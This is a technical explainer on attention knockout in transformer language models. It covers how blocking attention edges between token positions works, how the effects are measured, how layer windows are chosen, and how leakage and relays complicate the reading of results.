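# Attention knockout: blocking information flow between token positions in transformers

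## How information moves between token positions

In attention knockout, researchers block information flow from chosen token positions to others in chosen layers of a trained transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and measure how the output changes. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed the method under this name in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find out how a language model retrieves a fact. It was partly inspired by genetics, where researchers disable a gene and observe what the organism can no longer do. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that seeks to identify the algorithms a trained network runs. It requires access to a model's internals, so most published results come from small or open models.

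### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector layer by layer. The original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), used vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of 6 layers. Geva and colleagues studied two deeper models, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 (2019), which has 48 layers, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J (2021), which has 28.

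Every layer contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other positions, and the MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network, short for multilayer perceptron) transforms what a position already holds. Both add their output to the existing vector. Writing $x_t^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and leaving out the rescaling step called layer normalisation:

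$$x_t^{\ell} = x_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}$$

Here $a_t^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention sublayer and $m_t^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP sublayer. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries what earlier layers have added so that later layers can use it. An addition persists unless a later layer removes it, so information that arrives at a position in layer 10 may not affect the output until layer 30 uses it.

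After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into one number per vocabulary token, and a softmax (defined below) turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token. The model also predicts the next token at each earlier position, but only the prediction at the last position is used to continue the prompt.

Geva and colleagues illustrate fact retrieval with the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". If each word is one token, the positions have these roles:

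| Position | Token | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beats | subject |
| 2 | Music | subject, and the last-subject position |
| 3 | is | relation |
| 4 | owned | relation |
| 5 | by | last position, where the model predicts "Apple" |

The word "by" is also part of the relation, but Geva and colleagues treat the final position separately in their blocking experiments because the prediction comes from there. Position 2 has its own name because each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so "Music" is the only subject position with access to the whole subject.

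The vector at position 5 encodes the word "by" and nothing about music companies at the bottom of the network, but it yields "Apple" at the top. Information about the subject and the relation must have reached that position in between. Attention knockout is a way to find out which positions the information came from and in which layers it moved.

### What one attention head computes

An attention sublayer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each have their own learned matrices. Take a position $t$ that reads and a position $s$ that it reads from. One head first computes a query at $t$, and a key and a value at $s$, all from the vectors that the previous layer left behind:

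$$q_t = x_t W_Q, \qquad k_s = x_s W_K, \qquad v_s = x_s W_V$$

It then compares the query with the key to get an attention score, turns the scores into attention weights, and uses the weights to mix the values:

$$e_{t,s} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{t,s}, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(e_{t,s})}{\sum_u \exp(e_{t,u})}, \qquad o_t = \Big(\sum_s \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s\Big) W_O$$

The dot product $q_t \cdot k_s$ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions, so the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of components in the query vector, keeps the scores in a reasonable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$. They suspected that very large scores would slow training by pushing the softmax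 into regions where gradients almost vanish.

The causal mask $M_{t,s}$ is zero when $s$ is at or before $t$ and minus infinity when $s$ comes later. Since $\exp(-\infty)=0$, later positions get a weight of exactly zero. Vaswani and colleagues added the mask to the decoder, the half of their translation model that generates the output, so that no position could use the tokens it was supposed to predict. Attention knockout sets additional entries of the mask to minus infinity.

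The softmax converts the scores $e$ into weights $\alpha$, which are non-negative and sum to one for each reading position in each head. For illustration, suppose a head at "by" computes scores of 2, 3, 0, 1 and 1 for the five positions. The exponentials are about 7.4, 20.1, 1, 2.7 and 2.7, and dividing by their total gives weights of 0.22, 0.59, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.08, so "music" gets most of the weight. Changing any one score changes all five weights because they share a denominator.

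Finally, the head averages the value vectors with these weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. Adding up the outputs of all heads gives $a_t^{\ell}$. (Vaswani and colleagues describe this differently, as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent.)

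Elhage and colleagues also point out that the queries and keys determine where a head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it carries over from there and in what form. So two heads can have identical attention weights and still move entirely different information.

### Why attention is the only channel

Attention is the only part of a standard transformer whose formula sums over positions $s$; everything else works on one position at a time. Vaswani and colleagues describe the feed-forward network (MLP) as applied "to each position separately and identically". *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) notes that a general linear map could act across positions, but the MLP matrices act only on the components of each vector. The MLP output at "by" therefore depends only on the vector at "by". Layer normalisation uses the mean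 and spread of a single position's vector, and the residual addition doesn't mix positions either.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with zero layers, which turns a token into a vector and that vector directly into a prediction. At best, such a model can learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding MLP sublayers without attention would let the model compute a more complicated function, but only of the current token (and its position, if the model encodes it). Given "Beats Music is owned by", it could only guess what usually comes after "by".

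*Sightline* (2026) notes that hybrid models, unlike standard transformers, replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which pass information along the sequence by a different mechanism. Blocking attention in these models therefore stops only some of the information flow between token positions.

In a standard transformer, therefore, anything position 5 contains about Beats Music got there through attention. An edge is a connection through which attention can move information from one position to another in one layer. If researchers block some edges and "Apple" becomes much less probable, those edges probably carried information that the prediction depended on. Geva and colleagues justify their method this way.

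A five-token prompt has 15 pairs of positions per layer under the causal mask, counting each position paired with itself, which makes 720 edges over GPT-2's 48 layers. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes how a token influences later positions both directly and through the tokens in between. For example, "owned" can attend to "Music" in an early layer, and "by" can attend to "owned" in a later one. If a route is defined by which position holds the information after each layer, a 48-layer model has 19,600 routes from "Music" to "by", and only 48 of them are direct. Knowing that attention is the only channel between positions therefore narrows the search a good deal but does not identify the route.

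### Source and target

An attention head moves information from a source position, which supplies the key and value, to a target position, which supplies the query. When "by" reads from "Music", "Music" is the source and "by" is the target.

Papers differ in how they name the two positions, and confusing the terms can invert the meaning of a result. *Back to the Question* (2026), a knockout study of models that process images and text, uses the same convention. Elhage and colleagues say "source" and "destination", as does *Instruction Anchor* (2026), another knockout study. Geva and colleagues use the words the other way round. In their description of the block, the source is the position that loses access and the target is the position it can no longer read. They also write of attention edges "from" the last position "to" the subject, which is the direction of reading and the opposite of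 the direction in which information moves. The safest check is to see which position supplies the query.

### Why looking at the weights is not enough

Attention weights are easy to record and plot, and they seem to offer a way to trace information flow without blocking anything. If "by" puts 0.59 of its attention on "Music" in some head, this suggests that information from the subject moved to "by" in that head.

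But the weight is only one factor in the head's output, which contains the product $\alpha_{t,s}\, v_s W_O$, so a large weight on a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of raw weights and describes alternatives that measure the length of the weighted vectors. Even a large contribution to the residual stream need not matter, because later layers may not use it or may cancel it. A weight shows where a head reads, but not whether the model's output depends on what it read there. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), for example, the position with the largest causal effect on a model's answer to a number-theory problem received under 0.01 of the attention in the head examined.

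A token can receive a high attention weight and still contribute little information. The most common case is the attention sink, usually the first token in the sequence, whose value vector adds little. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, in five open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, the sink's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value vector in the same head.

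Raw weights also become a worse guide to where information came from as depth increases, because each position's vector absorbs information from other positions. In layer 20, attention to "owned" may deliver facts about "Music". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace information back through all the layers to the input tokens. Both treat the recorded weights as a graph. They average over heads, then mix each layer's weight matrix $W$ equally with the identity matrix, $A = \tfrac12 W + \tfrac12 I$, to account for the residual stream carrying each position's own vector forward.

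Attention rollout treats each number in $A$ as the proportion of information passed along that edge. It multiplies the numbers along each path and sums over all paths to get the total influence of one token on a later vector, which is equivalent to multiplying the matrices of successive layers. Attention flow treats the same numbers as capacities and computes the maximum flow that the network could carry between two points, so a single path can carry only as much as the smallest capacity along it. Suppose "owned" attends to "Music" with weight 0.4 in one layer and "by" attends to "owned" with weight 0.5 in the next. After the mixing step, these weights become 0.2 and 0.25. The path then has a value of 0.05 under rollout and 0.2 under flow.

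Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small 6-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They measured each input token's importance by replacing it with a placeholder and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 test sentences, raw attention in the final layer had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these importance scores, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the first layer, raw attention did better, at 0.69 compared with 0.32 for both other methods. This is consistent with the idea that raw attention is less informative in later layers because the layers below have already mixed information between tokens.

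That is a clear improvement, but on one small model trained for one task. On DistilBERT, a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the final-layer correlations with a gradient-based importance measure were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, so none of the three was very useful. All of these models also lacked a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models with a causal mask, such as GPT-2, rollout and flow will be biased towards early tokens unless researchers correct for the number of positions each token can read. Attention flow also requires computation that grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the prompt length multiplies the work by 16. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers seldom use it.

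*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) continues this line of work by filtering attention graphs into multi-step routes that lead to a model's answer, and explicitly does not claim that attention fully explains the reasoning. Rollout and flow have the same basic problem as the attention weights they use. Those weights come from an undisturbed run, so rearranging them cannot show what the model would have answered if some piece of information had been blocked. Finding that out requires changing the computation and running it again.

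The best-known way to do so is activation patching, which copies an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention among the method's other names. The worked example in *PatchLens* (2026) copies an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the other answer. (*PatchLens* calls the two prompts "source" and "target", which is unrelated to source and target positions.) Attention knockout cuts the connection between two positions instead of replacing an internal state.

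## Blocking an edge, step by step

Attention knockout compares two runs of the same model on the same prompt, one normal and one with some edges blocked:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability $p_1$ of its answer.
2. Choose the source positions $S$, the target positions $T$, the layers and the heads.
3. Run the model again. In each chosen head and layer, set the mask entry $M_{t,s}$ to minus infinity for every target $t$ in $T$ and every source $s$ in $S$, before the softmax.
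4. Let the rest of the forward pass (the computation from input to prediction) run as usual.
5. Record the probability $p_2$ of the original answer in the second run, and compare it with $p_1$.

Researchers usually block several consecutive layers at once, for reasons that the next section explains.

Suppose the last position of "Beats Music is owned by" may not read the subject. Then $S = \{1, 2\}$ and $T = \{5\}$, and the mask in each blocked layer becomes:

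$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\infty & -\infty & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & -\infty & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -\infty \\ -\infty & -\infty & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is a target position and each column is a source position. The ordinary causal mask blocks the entries above the diagonal, and the knockout also blocks the first two entries of the bottom row. "By" therefore gives "Beats" and "Music" a weight of exactly zero, so their value vectors add nothing to its attention output. It can still attend to "is", "owned" and itself, and those three weights rise so that they sum to one.

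It is easy to swap the rows and columns by mistake. The causal mask already sets the entries in column 5 of rows 1 and 2 to minus infinity, so a researcher who put the block there would change nothing and might conclude that the edges carried no information. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) swap the indices in a formula in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The first index in their causal mask is the position that attends, but in their knockout formula it is the position attended to. Taken literally, the formula would not stop a question from attending to an image that comes before it. They report large effects from that block, so their code presumably uses the correct order.

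### What changes and what stays the same

Suppose researchers block these two edges in layer 20 of GPT-2 and nowhere else. The attention output at "by" changes in that layer because it lacks the contributions from "Beats" and "Music". The layer's MLP then receives a changed vector. (In GPT-J, as Geva and colleagues note, the attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel, so the block first affects the MLP at "by" one layer later.) From layer 21 on, the query, key and value at "by" all come from the changed vector, so the attention from "by" to "owned" may change too, although nobody blocked that edge.

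The parameters, the input and the other rows of attention weights in layer 20 stay the same. In this example, the vectors at positions 1 to 4 are identical to those of the normal run in all 48 layers, since no earlier position can attend to "by". The main difference from deleting "Beats Music" from the prompt is that deletion would also change the vectors at "is" and "owned", which may have picked up information about the subject in early layers.

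When the target is not the last position, the effect reaches the last position only through later layers. If "owned" is blocked from reading "Music" in layer 20, its vector changes, and "by" can read the changed vector from layer 21 on. Zhang and colleagues used this to study how models combine images with text. They blocked the question positions from reading the image and measured the answer at the last position, which could still read both the image and the question. Any change in the answer therefore had to start at the question positions.

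### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is the relative change in the probability of the original answer, which Zhang and colleagues define as:

$$\frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

If "Apple" has a probability of 0.40 in the normal run and 0.16 in the blocked run, the change is −60%. The change cannot fall below −100%, but it has no upper limit. For example, a rise from 0.05 to 0.15 is +200%. A few prompts with a low starting probability can therefore distort an average.

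The starting probability also affects how large a drop looks. Suppose a block lowers the answer's logit (its raw score before the final softmax) by 1.65 and leaves the other logits unchanged. An answer that started at 0.99 falls to 0.95, a relative change of −4%, while an answer that started at 0.50 falls to 0.16, a relative change of −68%.

candle_mi, an open-source interpretability library written in Rust, reports the change in a chosen token's logit, which avoids this problem. It also computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the whole probability distribution has moved, and lists the tokens whose probabilities changed most. That list is useful because a drop in the original answer doesn't tell researchers what replaced it, or whether anything did. "Apple" could fall from 0.40 to 0.16 and still be the most probable token.

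When an answer was longer than one token, Geva and colleagues measured only the first token, such as "Wash" for "Washington". Zhang and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with the last token of the answer and got similar results.

### Using only prompts that the model answers correctly

Most knockout studies discard the prompts that the model gets wrong. Geva and colleagues took factual queries from CounterFact, a dataset of statements about named subjects, and kept a random sample of those that each model completed correctly: 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. Zhang and colleagues first kept 6 of the 15 question groups in an image dataset, dropping most of the groups that consisted of simple yes/no questions and had low accuracy. From these 6 groups, they used only the questions that the model under study answered correctly.

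The experiment uses only prompts the model answers correctly, because if the model never retrieved the fact, there is no retrieval to interrupt. The results therefore describe successful answers to fairly easy questions, and information may take a different route when the model fails. A correct answer can also be a guess. If "Apple" is simply a common continuation of "is owned by", blocking the subject will have little effect. And since every answer starts out correct, the experiment can't show whether a block would ever correct a wrong one.

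*Back to the Question* shows that testing knockout only on examples the model already answers correctly misses the errors it repairs and records only the answers it breaks. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with about 7 billion parameters that processes images and text, received one relevant image and five irrelevant ones. Blocking the text positions from reading the irrelevant images in layers 9–17 repaired 47% of the errors those images had caused and broke 5% of the correct answers.

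### Choices that alter the result

#### All heads or some

Geva and colleagues block every head in a layer, and so does *Instruction Anchor*. This tests whether information moves between two positions, but not which heads move it. Blocking only selected heads can test that, but a small effect is then harder to interpret because other heads may carry the same information.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, blocked attention edges in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. They swapped the options' names and counted how often one version of the model followed the name instead of the description. When they stopped the position that scores each option from attending to that option's name, in all 16 heads of four layers, the rate fell from 66.9% to 16.2%. They also replaced the output of one head at a time with its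 average, which removes the information specific to each input. On a smaller sample, replacing any single head's output lowered the rate by at most 8.8 points. Testing heads one at a time could therefore have missed how much the model depended on these edges.

Studies that block selected heads need a comparison with randomly chosen ones. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of vision-language models, 88.2% of answers were preserved when 32 heads were blocked from attending to the image. Also blocking a selected group of other heads lowered this to 82.1–86.2%. When random heads replaced that group, the figure was 87.8–92.9%, which the study treats as no real difference.

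#### Finding the right positions

The mask is defined over token positions, so the words to be blocked must first be matched to tokens. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Blocking only the first three leaves open the last, which is the only one of the four positions that can hold information about the whole name. Tokenising the name on its own to count its tokens is risky, because many tokenisers split a word differently after a space than at the start of a text. Some also add a special token at the beginning, which shifts every position by one. It is safer to tokenise the full prompt and look up which tokens cover the subject's characters.

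Prompts also contain tokens with no content, such as start markers and line breaks. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates these from the instruction in models that control robots. One of the models, π0.5, completed an average of 96.9% of simulated tasks across four task sets. Blocking all text while the model generated its actions lowered this average to 83.1%, but blocking only the instruction lowered it by 1.3 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from blocking the start marker and the line break, so the 13.8-point drop shouldn't be read as a measure of how much the model used its instructions.

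#### Fused attention kernels

Many models run attention through a fused kernel, a GPU routine that computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum in one operation. These routines save time and memory because they never store the full matrix of scores. Some accept only standard masks, such as the causal one, and don't allow edits to individual scores. If the surrounding code drops the extra mask without an error, the model's output will stay the same, as if the edges didn't matter.

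The usual solution is to switch to a slower implementation, often called "eager" attention, that performs each step separately. Khan and colleagues replaced the attention function in Laya's encoder this way and ran it in 32-bit arithmetic. For each head, candle_mi builds a separate matrix of zeros and minus infinities and adds it to the scores.

#### Prompt processing or generation

A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, often called prefill, and then generates its output one token at a time. It stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For each new token, the model computes only that token's query, key and value and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

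The timing of the block matters. If researchers block only during generation, the model has already computed the prompt's cached keys and values without the block, so "Owned" may already contain information about "Music" that new tokens can get from there. The first generated token is unaffected because its prediction comes from the last prompt position. If researchers block only during prompt processing, the changed vectors stay in the cache, but new tokens can attend directly to the original sources. Researchers also need to build a new cache, since reusing one from the normal run would undo part of the block.

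For a one-token answer such as "Apple", blocking during prompt processing is enough. *Back to the Question*, whose multiple-choice answers are single letters, does this. For longer outputs, researchers must choose whether to block during prompt processing or during generation. Shi and colleagues tested both options on OpenVLA, another robot-control model, which normally succeeded 75.5% of the time on a set of spatial tasks. Blocking access to the image during generation reduced the success rate to 44.0%, while blocking it during prompt processing reduced the rate to zero. If they had tested only the generation block, they would have badly underestimated how much the model relied on the image.

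### Sanity checks

An error in the code often looks like a finding, usually that an edge has no effect. Several cheap checks catch the common ones:

- With no edges blocked, the modified code should reproduce the stock model. On 48 inputs, Khan and colleagues found a largest logit difference of 0.00006 and the same top answer every time.
- Each blocked weight should be zero, and each row of weights should still sum to one.
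- In a model with a causal mask, all positions before the first target should have the same vectors as in the normal run, apart from rounding.
- Every target needs at least one position that it can still read. Position 1 can read only itself, so blocking that edge with minus infinity makes the softmax divide zero by zero. Some code adds a large negative number instead, and then the single weight stays at one and the block does nothing.
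- Researchers should convert the chosen positions back into text and read them. candle_mi has a validation function that rejects positions outside the prompt, but the function that builds the mask skips them without an error, so a user who forgets to validate may block nothing.

These checks show that the code blocks the intended edges. Control experiments are also needed to tell whether a drop reflects lost information or a general disturbance.

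### Where the idea came from

Geva and colleagues credit genetics and *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) for the idea of disabling part of a system, which they applied to the connections between positions. *Interpretability in the Wild* searched GPT-2 small for a circuit, meaning a limited set of components that together perform a task, in this case completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Geva and colleagues also use the term "sublayer knockout" for a different intervention, setting the whole output of an attention or MLP sublayer to zero at one position.

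At the same time, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) were zeroing value vectors, which Geva and colleagues describe as having the same blocking effect. A later section compares this method with knockout.

The analogy with genetics is useful but loose. An organism that lacks a gene from the start may compensate as it develops. An attention knockout lasts for one run of a trained model, so the model can't learn a way around it and can only use routes that already exist.

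## Choosing the layers to block: windows, leakage and indirect routes

A trained model often has many such routes. If attention from "by" to "Music" is blocked in layer 20, information from "Music" may already have reached "by" in layer 12, or may reach it later through "owned". Leakage is information that reaches the target despite the block, through other layers or other positions. Geva and colleagues list leakage among the limitations of their method, and they block a range of layers instead of one because of it.

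Leakage makes blocked edges look less important than they are, so it is mainly a problem for null results. If blocking edges makes the answer much less probable, those edges mattered even if some information leaked, unless the drop comes from a general disturbance to the model's computation.

### Routes between three positions

Suppose a model has four layers and three positions, in this order: a source S, an intermediate position M and a target T. Information from S can reach T directly in any of the four layers. It can also go through M, if M reads S in one layer and T reads M in a later one. That makes 4 direct routes and 6 indirect ones, since there are six ways to pick an earlier and a later layer out of four. Different blocks leave different routes open:

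| Block | Direct routes left | Indirect routes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| T cannot read S in layer 3 | 3 | 6 |
| T cannot read S in layers 2–3 | 2 | 6 |
| T cannot read S in any layer | 0 | 6 |
| M cannot read S in any layer | 4 | 0 |
| T and M cannot read S in layers 2–3 | 2 | 3 |
| T and M cannot read S in any layer | 0 | 0 |
| T cannot read S or M in any layer | 0 | 0 |

Blocking T from S in every layer still leaves more than half of the routes open. The last two blocks both cut S off completely, but the final one also removes M's own contribution. In "Beats Music is owned by", the final block would remove part of the relation along with the subject, so a drop could come from losing either one.

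Most of these routes probably carry little information. In layer 1, for example, T can get hardly anything from S beyond the word itself, because S's representation does not yet include any context. The count shows only how many routes a block leaves open, and in a real prompt every position between S and T can serve as M.

### What each design tests

Researchers choose among five designs, which answer different questions:

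| Design | Question | Routes that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Block T from S in one layer | Does the answer depend on reading in this particular layer? | Direct reading in all other layers; indirect routes |
| Block T from S in a sliding window | Does the answer depend on reading around this depth? | Direct reading outside the window; indirect routes |
| Block T from S in all layers | Does T need to read S directly at all? | Indirect routes |
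| Block S from every later position | Does the answer need anything from S? | None, if the block covers all layers |
| Block everything except a few edges | Are these edges enough? | The chosen edges, and whatever their sources have already gathered |

Researchers can also block S from every later position from a chosen layer onward, to find out when the rest of the model has finished using it. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) did this with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that processes video, sound and text. The last position's attention to the video rises sharply in layer 31 of 36, counting from zero. Yet when the researchers blocked all text positions from attending to the video and sound from that layer on, accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions about speakers in videos went from 42.24% to 42.52%. The text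 positions apparently already had the information they needed, and the late attention went mostly to attention sinks among the video tokens.

On a second benchmark, with 1,047 questions, discarding the video tokens from layer 26 on barely changed accuracy (45.85%, compared with 45.75% normally). However, accuracy could stay the same even if the model became less confident.

### How wide the window should be

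The sliding window is the most common design. Researchers block $k$ consecutive layers, record the effect, move the window up one layer and repeat, which gives a curve with one point per window. Geva and colleagues used $k = 9$ for GPT-2 and $k = 5$ for GPT-J, which are 19% and 18% of each model's layers, respectively.

They also repeated the experiment with $k$ = 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 in both models, blocking the last position from reading either the subject or the relation. The same two stages appeared at nearly every width, with the prediction depending on the relation positions in early layers and on the subject positions in later ones. The exception was GPT-2 with $k = 1$, where blocking the relation positions caused no significant change. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may process information from the relation in several layers.

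That leaves open whether each layer contributes a little or whether other layers compensate when one is blocked. With the standard windows, blocking the relation positions lowered the answer's probability by 35–45% in the two models. If nine layers contributed equally, each would account for only 4–5%, which would be hard to see in a plot.

The drops also grew with $k$. This may be because a wider window closes more leaks, but Geva and colleagues also expected larger drops because removing more edges stops the model from processing the input properly. A larger drop therefore doesn't show that a wider window is better. One remedy is to block other edges over the same number of layers. When Khan and colleagues did this with six other kinds of edges in Laya, the rate at which the model followed an option's name changed by at most 5.9 points, compared with about 51 for the edges they were studying.

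Other studies have run similar tests:

- Suharitdamrong and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 11 on questions about who is speaking. Widths of 1 and 3 gave shallow, noisy drops, which they attribute to information bypassing the block. With 11 layers, the drop from blocking the last position's access to the question became so broad that they could no longer see where it ended. Both 7 and 9 worked well, and they chose 7. One reason was that the 7-billion-parameter version has only 28 layers, so a window of 9 would cover about a third of it.
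- *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applied a similar block to Mamba, a language model that moves information between positions without softmax attention. In the 130-million-parameter version, small windows gave short, sharp drops and large ones gave smooth curves, but the most sensitive layers for subject information stayed the same. The study recommends smaller windows for smaller models, since 9 layers already make up 37.5% of this one.
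- *Instruction Anchor* used a width of 3. At other widths, the values for Qwen2.5-VL-7B shifted slightly and the pattern held.

In these models, window width mostly affects how deep and sharp the drops are. It seldom changes which routes matter or in what order. But the tests cover a handful of models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the GPT-2 exception shows that a very narrow window can miss a route entirely.

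Very wide windows have the opposite problem. In GPT-J's 28 layers, every complete 21-layer window includes layers 8 to 21, so comparing these windows cannot show which of those 14 layers matter.

### Bottlenecks and distributed routes

Shi and colleagues used several window widths in their study of robot-control models. They first blocked a route in all layers to see whether the model needed it. They then blocked it in one layer at a time, and finally in windows of 3, 5 and 7 layers centred on each layer. If blocking all layers is destructive but every local block has only a mild effect, they consider the route distributed across layers. If blocking a narrow window causes a large drop, they treat those layers as a candidate bottleneck.

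The model π0.5 shows both patterns on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, where it normally succeeds 93.5% of the time. Blocking its access to the image during generation reduced success to zero when applied in all layers, and to 4% when applied locally at the most vulnerable depth. Blocking its access to the text in all layers reduced success to 39%, but no local block had much effect. By the rule above, the image passes through a bottleneck and the text route is distributed. The width of the bottleneck is somewhat unclear, because Shi and colleagues describe the low point as a single vulnerable layer, but their matching plots for the other three task sets use seven-layer windows.

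OpenVLA behaved differently. Locally blocking its access to the text reduced success to zero at several depths, and Shi and colleagues conclude that critical information is more broadly distributed in this model. "Distributed" here means nearly the opposite of what it means in their rule. π0.5 can do without any one stretch of layers reading the text, whereas OpenVLA seems to need several stretches and to fail if any one of them is blocked. Because a plot with many low points and a plot with none can both be called distributed, it helps to ask whether the layers can replace each other.

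### Leaving only a few edges open

Blocking a route tests whether the model needs it, but does not show whether the route is enough by itself. To test whether it is enough, researchers can block every edge into the target except a few and check what the model can still do.

Geva and colleagues first tried this within the subject. They blocked GPT-2's last position from reading all subject positions but one. The prediction usually survived if the last-subject position stayed open, and typically suffered by 50–100% if only an earlier one did. For "Beats Music", reading "Music" would be enough and reading "Beats" would not. (The relation positions stayed open throughout, so the test compares only the subject positions with each other.)

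A stricter version closed the relation positions too. Here the measure was how often the attention output at the last position pointed to the model's final answer. Geva and colleagues converted that output directly into vocabulary scores and counted the prompts for which the answer came first in at least one layer:

| What the last position could read | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
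| Only the last-subject position and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Everything except those two | 32.8% | 40.3% |
| Only the first position | 0% | 0% |

In GPT-2, these two positions preserved about two thirds of the normal rate, more than all the others together. Geva and colleagues take this as a sign that the critical information is concentrated there. Their GPT-J results fit that reading less well, because the two positions preserved less than all the others together. The measure also doesn't show whether the model's final prediction stayed the same.

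A failed sufficiency test is hard to interpret. With only two edges open, the target has to put all its attention on them, which it would rarely do normally, and the model may fail for that reason even if the edges carry enough information. A successful test shows that the target can get the necessary information from the open positions, but not where that information started, because an open edge from "Music" also carries any information that "Music" received from "Beats". A later section describes how researchers used this design to study mental arithmetic.

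### What a peak shows

A peak in a sliding-window plot (a group of windows with a large effect) supports the fairly narrow claim that the model relies on the target attending to the source somewhere in these layers when attention outside the window is left unblocked.

The target may have first picked up the information from the source in much earlier layers, without the model using it for its answer. Khan and colleagues could identify an option's name from the vector at its scoring position in Laya from layer 0 on, although the model depended on reading that name in layers 14–17.

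A single layer can also produce a wide trough in the plot. Suppose that only layer 30 of GPT-2 matters and $k = 9$. All nine windows that contain layer 30 will show the drop, so the trough will be nine layers wide. The same trough could also come from several layers that each contribute to the effect, as in Laya, where no single-layer block matched the four-layer one. Telling the two cases apart requires narrower windows.

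Papers label windows differently, which matters when comparing their plots. Geva and colleagues label each window by its middle layer, while *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* uses the first layer, so the same nine-layer window appears four layers further left on its plots. A nine-layer window centred on the first layer covers only five layers, because the other four would fall outside the network. Effects at either end of a plot may look small partly because the windows there cover fewer layers.

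Two peaks can appear without a relay, although researchers often read them as evidence of one. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that blocking attention from the question to the video mattered in the middle layers, and blocking attention from the last position to the question mattered in late layers. This order fits a relay in which the question tokens collect information from the video and pass it on. But the last position also needs information from the question itself, so the late-layer effect would probably occur even if no video information travelled that way.

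Blocking the last position from reading the video directly had almost no effect, which is the better evidence for the relay. This isn't conclusive, because with a seven-layer window the last position can still read the video directly in the other 29 layers. Blocking direct reading in all layers at once would be a stronger test.

### What a flat line can mean

If no window changes the answer and the code works as intended, there are three likely explanations:

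- The answer does not depend on the source.
- The source is redundant. If a prompt names the same company twice, the target can use either mention, and blocking one of them may change nothing.
- Information leaks. The target reads the source in layers outside the window, or another position relays the information.

*Instruction Anchor* provides a clear case of a relay. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to describe photographs that came with misleading text, and the researchers blocked layers 14–16. They scored the captions with CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches those that people wrote. The score was 18.6 normally and 18.4 when the generated words could not read the image. When the instruction could not read the image, it fell to 0.8, even though the generated words still had direct access. Testing only the direct edges would have suggested that the captions hardly depended on the image. (A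 score of 0.8 is so low that the model may have stopped producing usable captions, so it is a poor measure of how much image information was lost.)

Further blocks can narrow down the explanation, starting with one that stops the target from attending to the source in any layer. If the answer changes, the target was getting information directly from the source in more than one stretch of layers. If it doesn't, the answer doesn't require direct attention from the target to the source, and the next step is to stop every later position from attending to the source. A change then suggests a relay, and blocking candidate positions one at a time can help find it.

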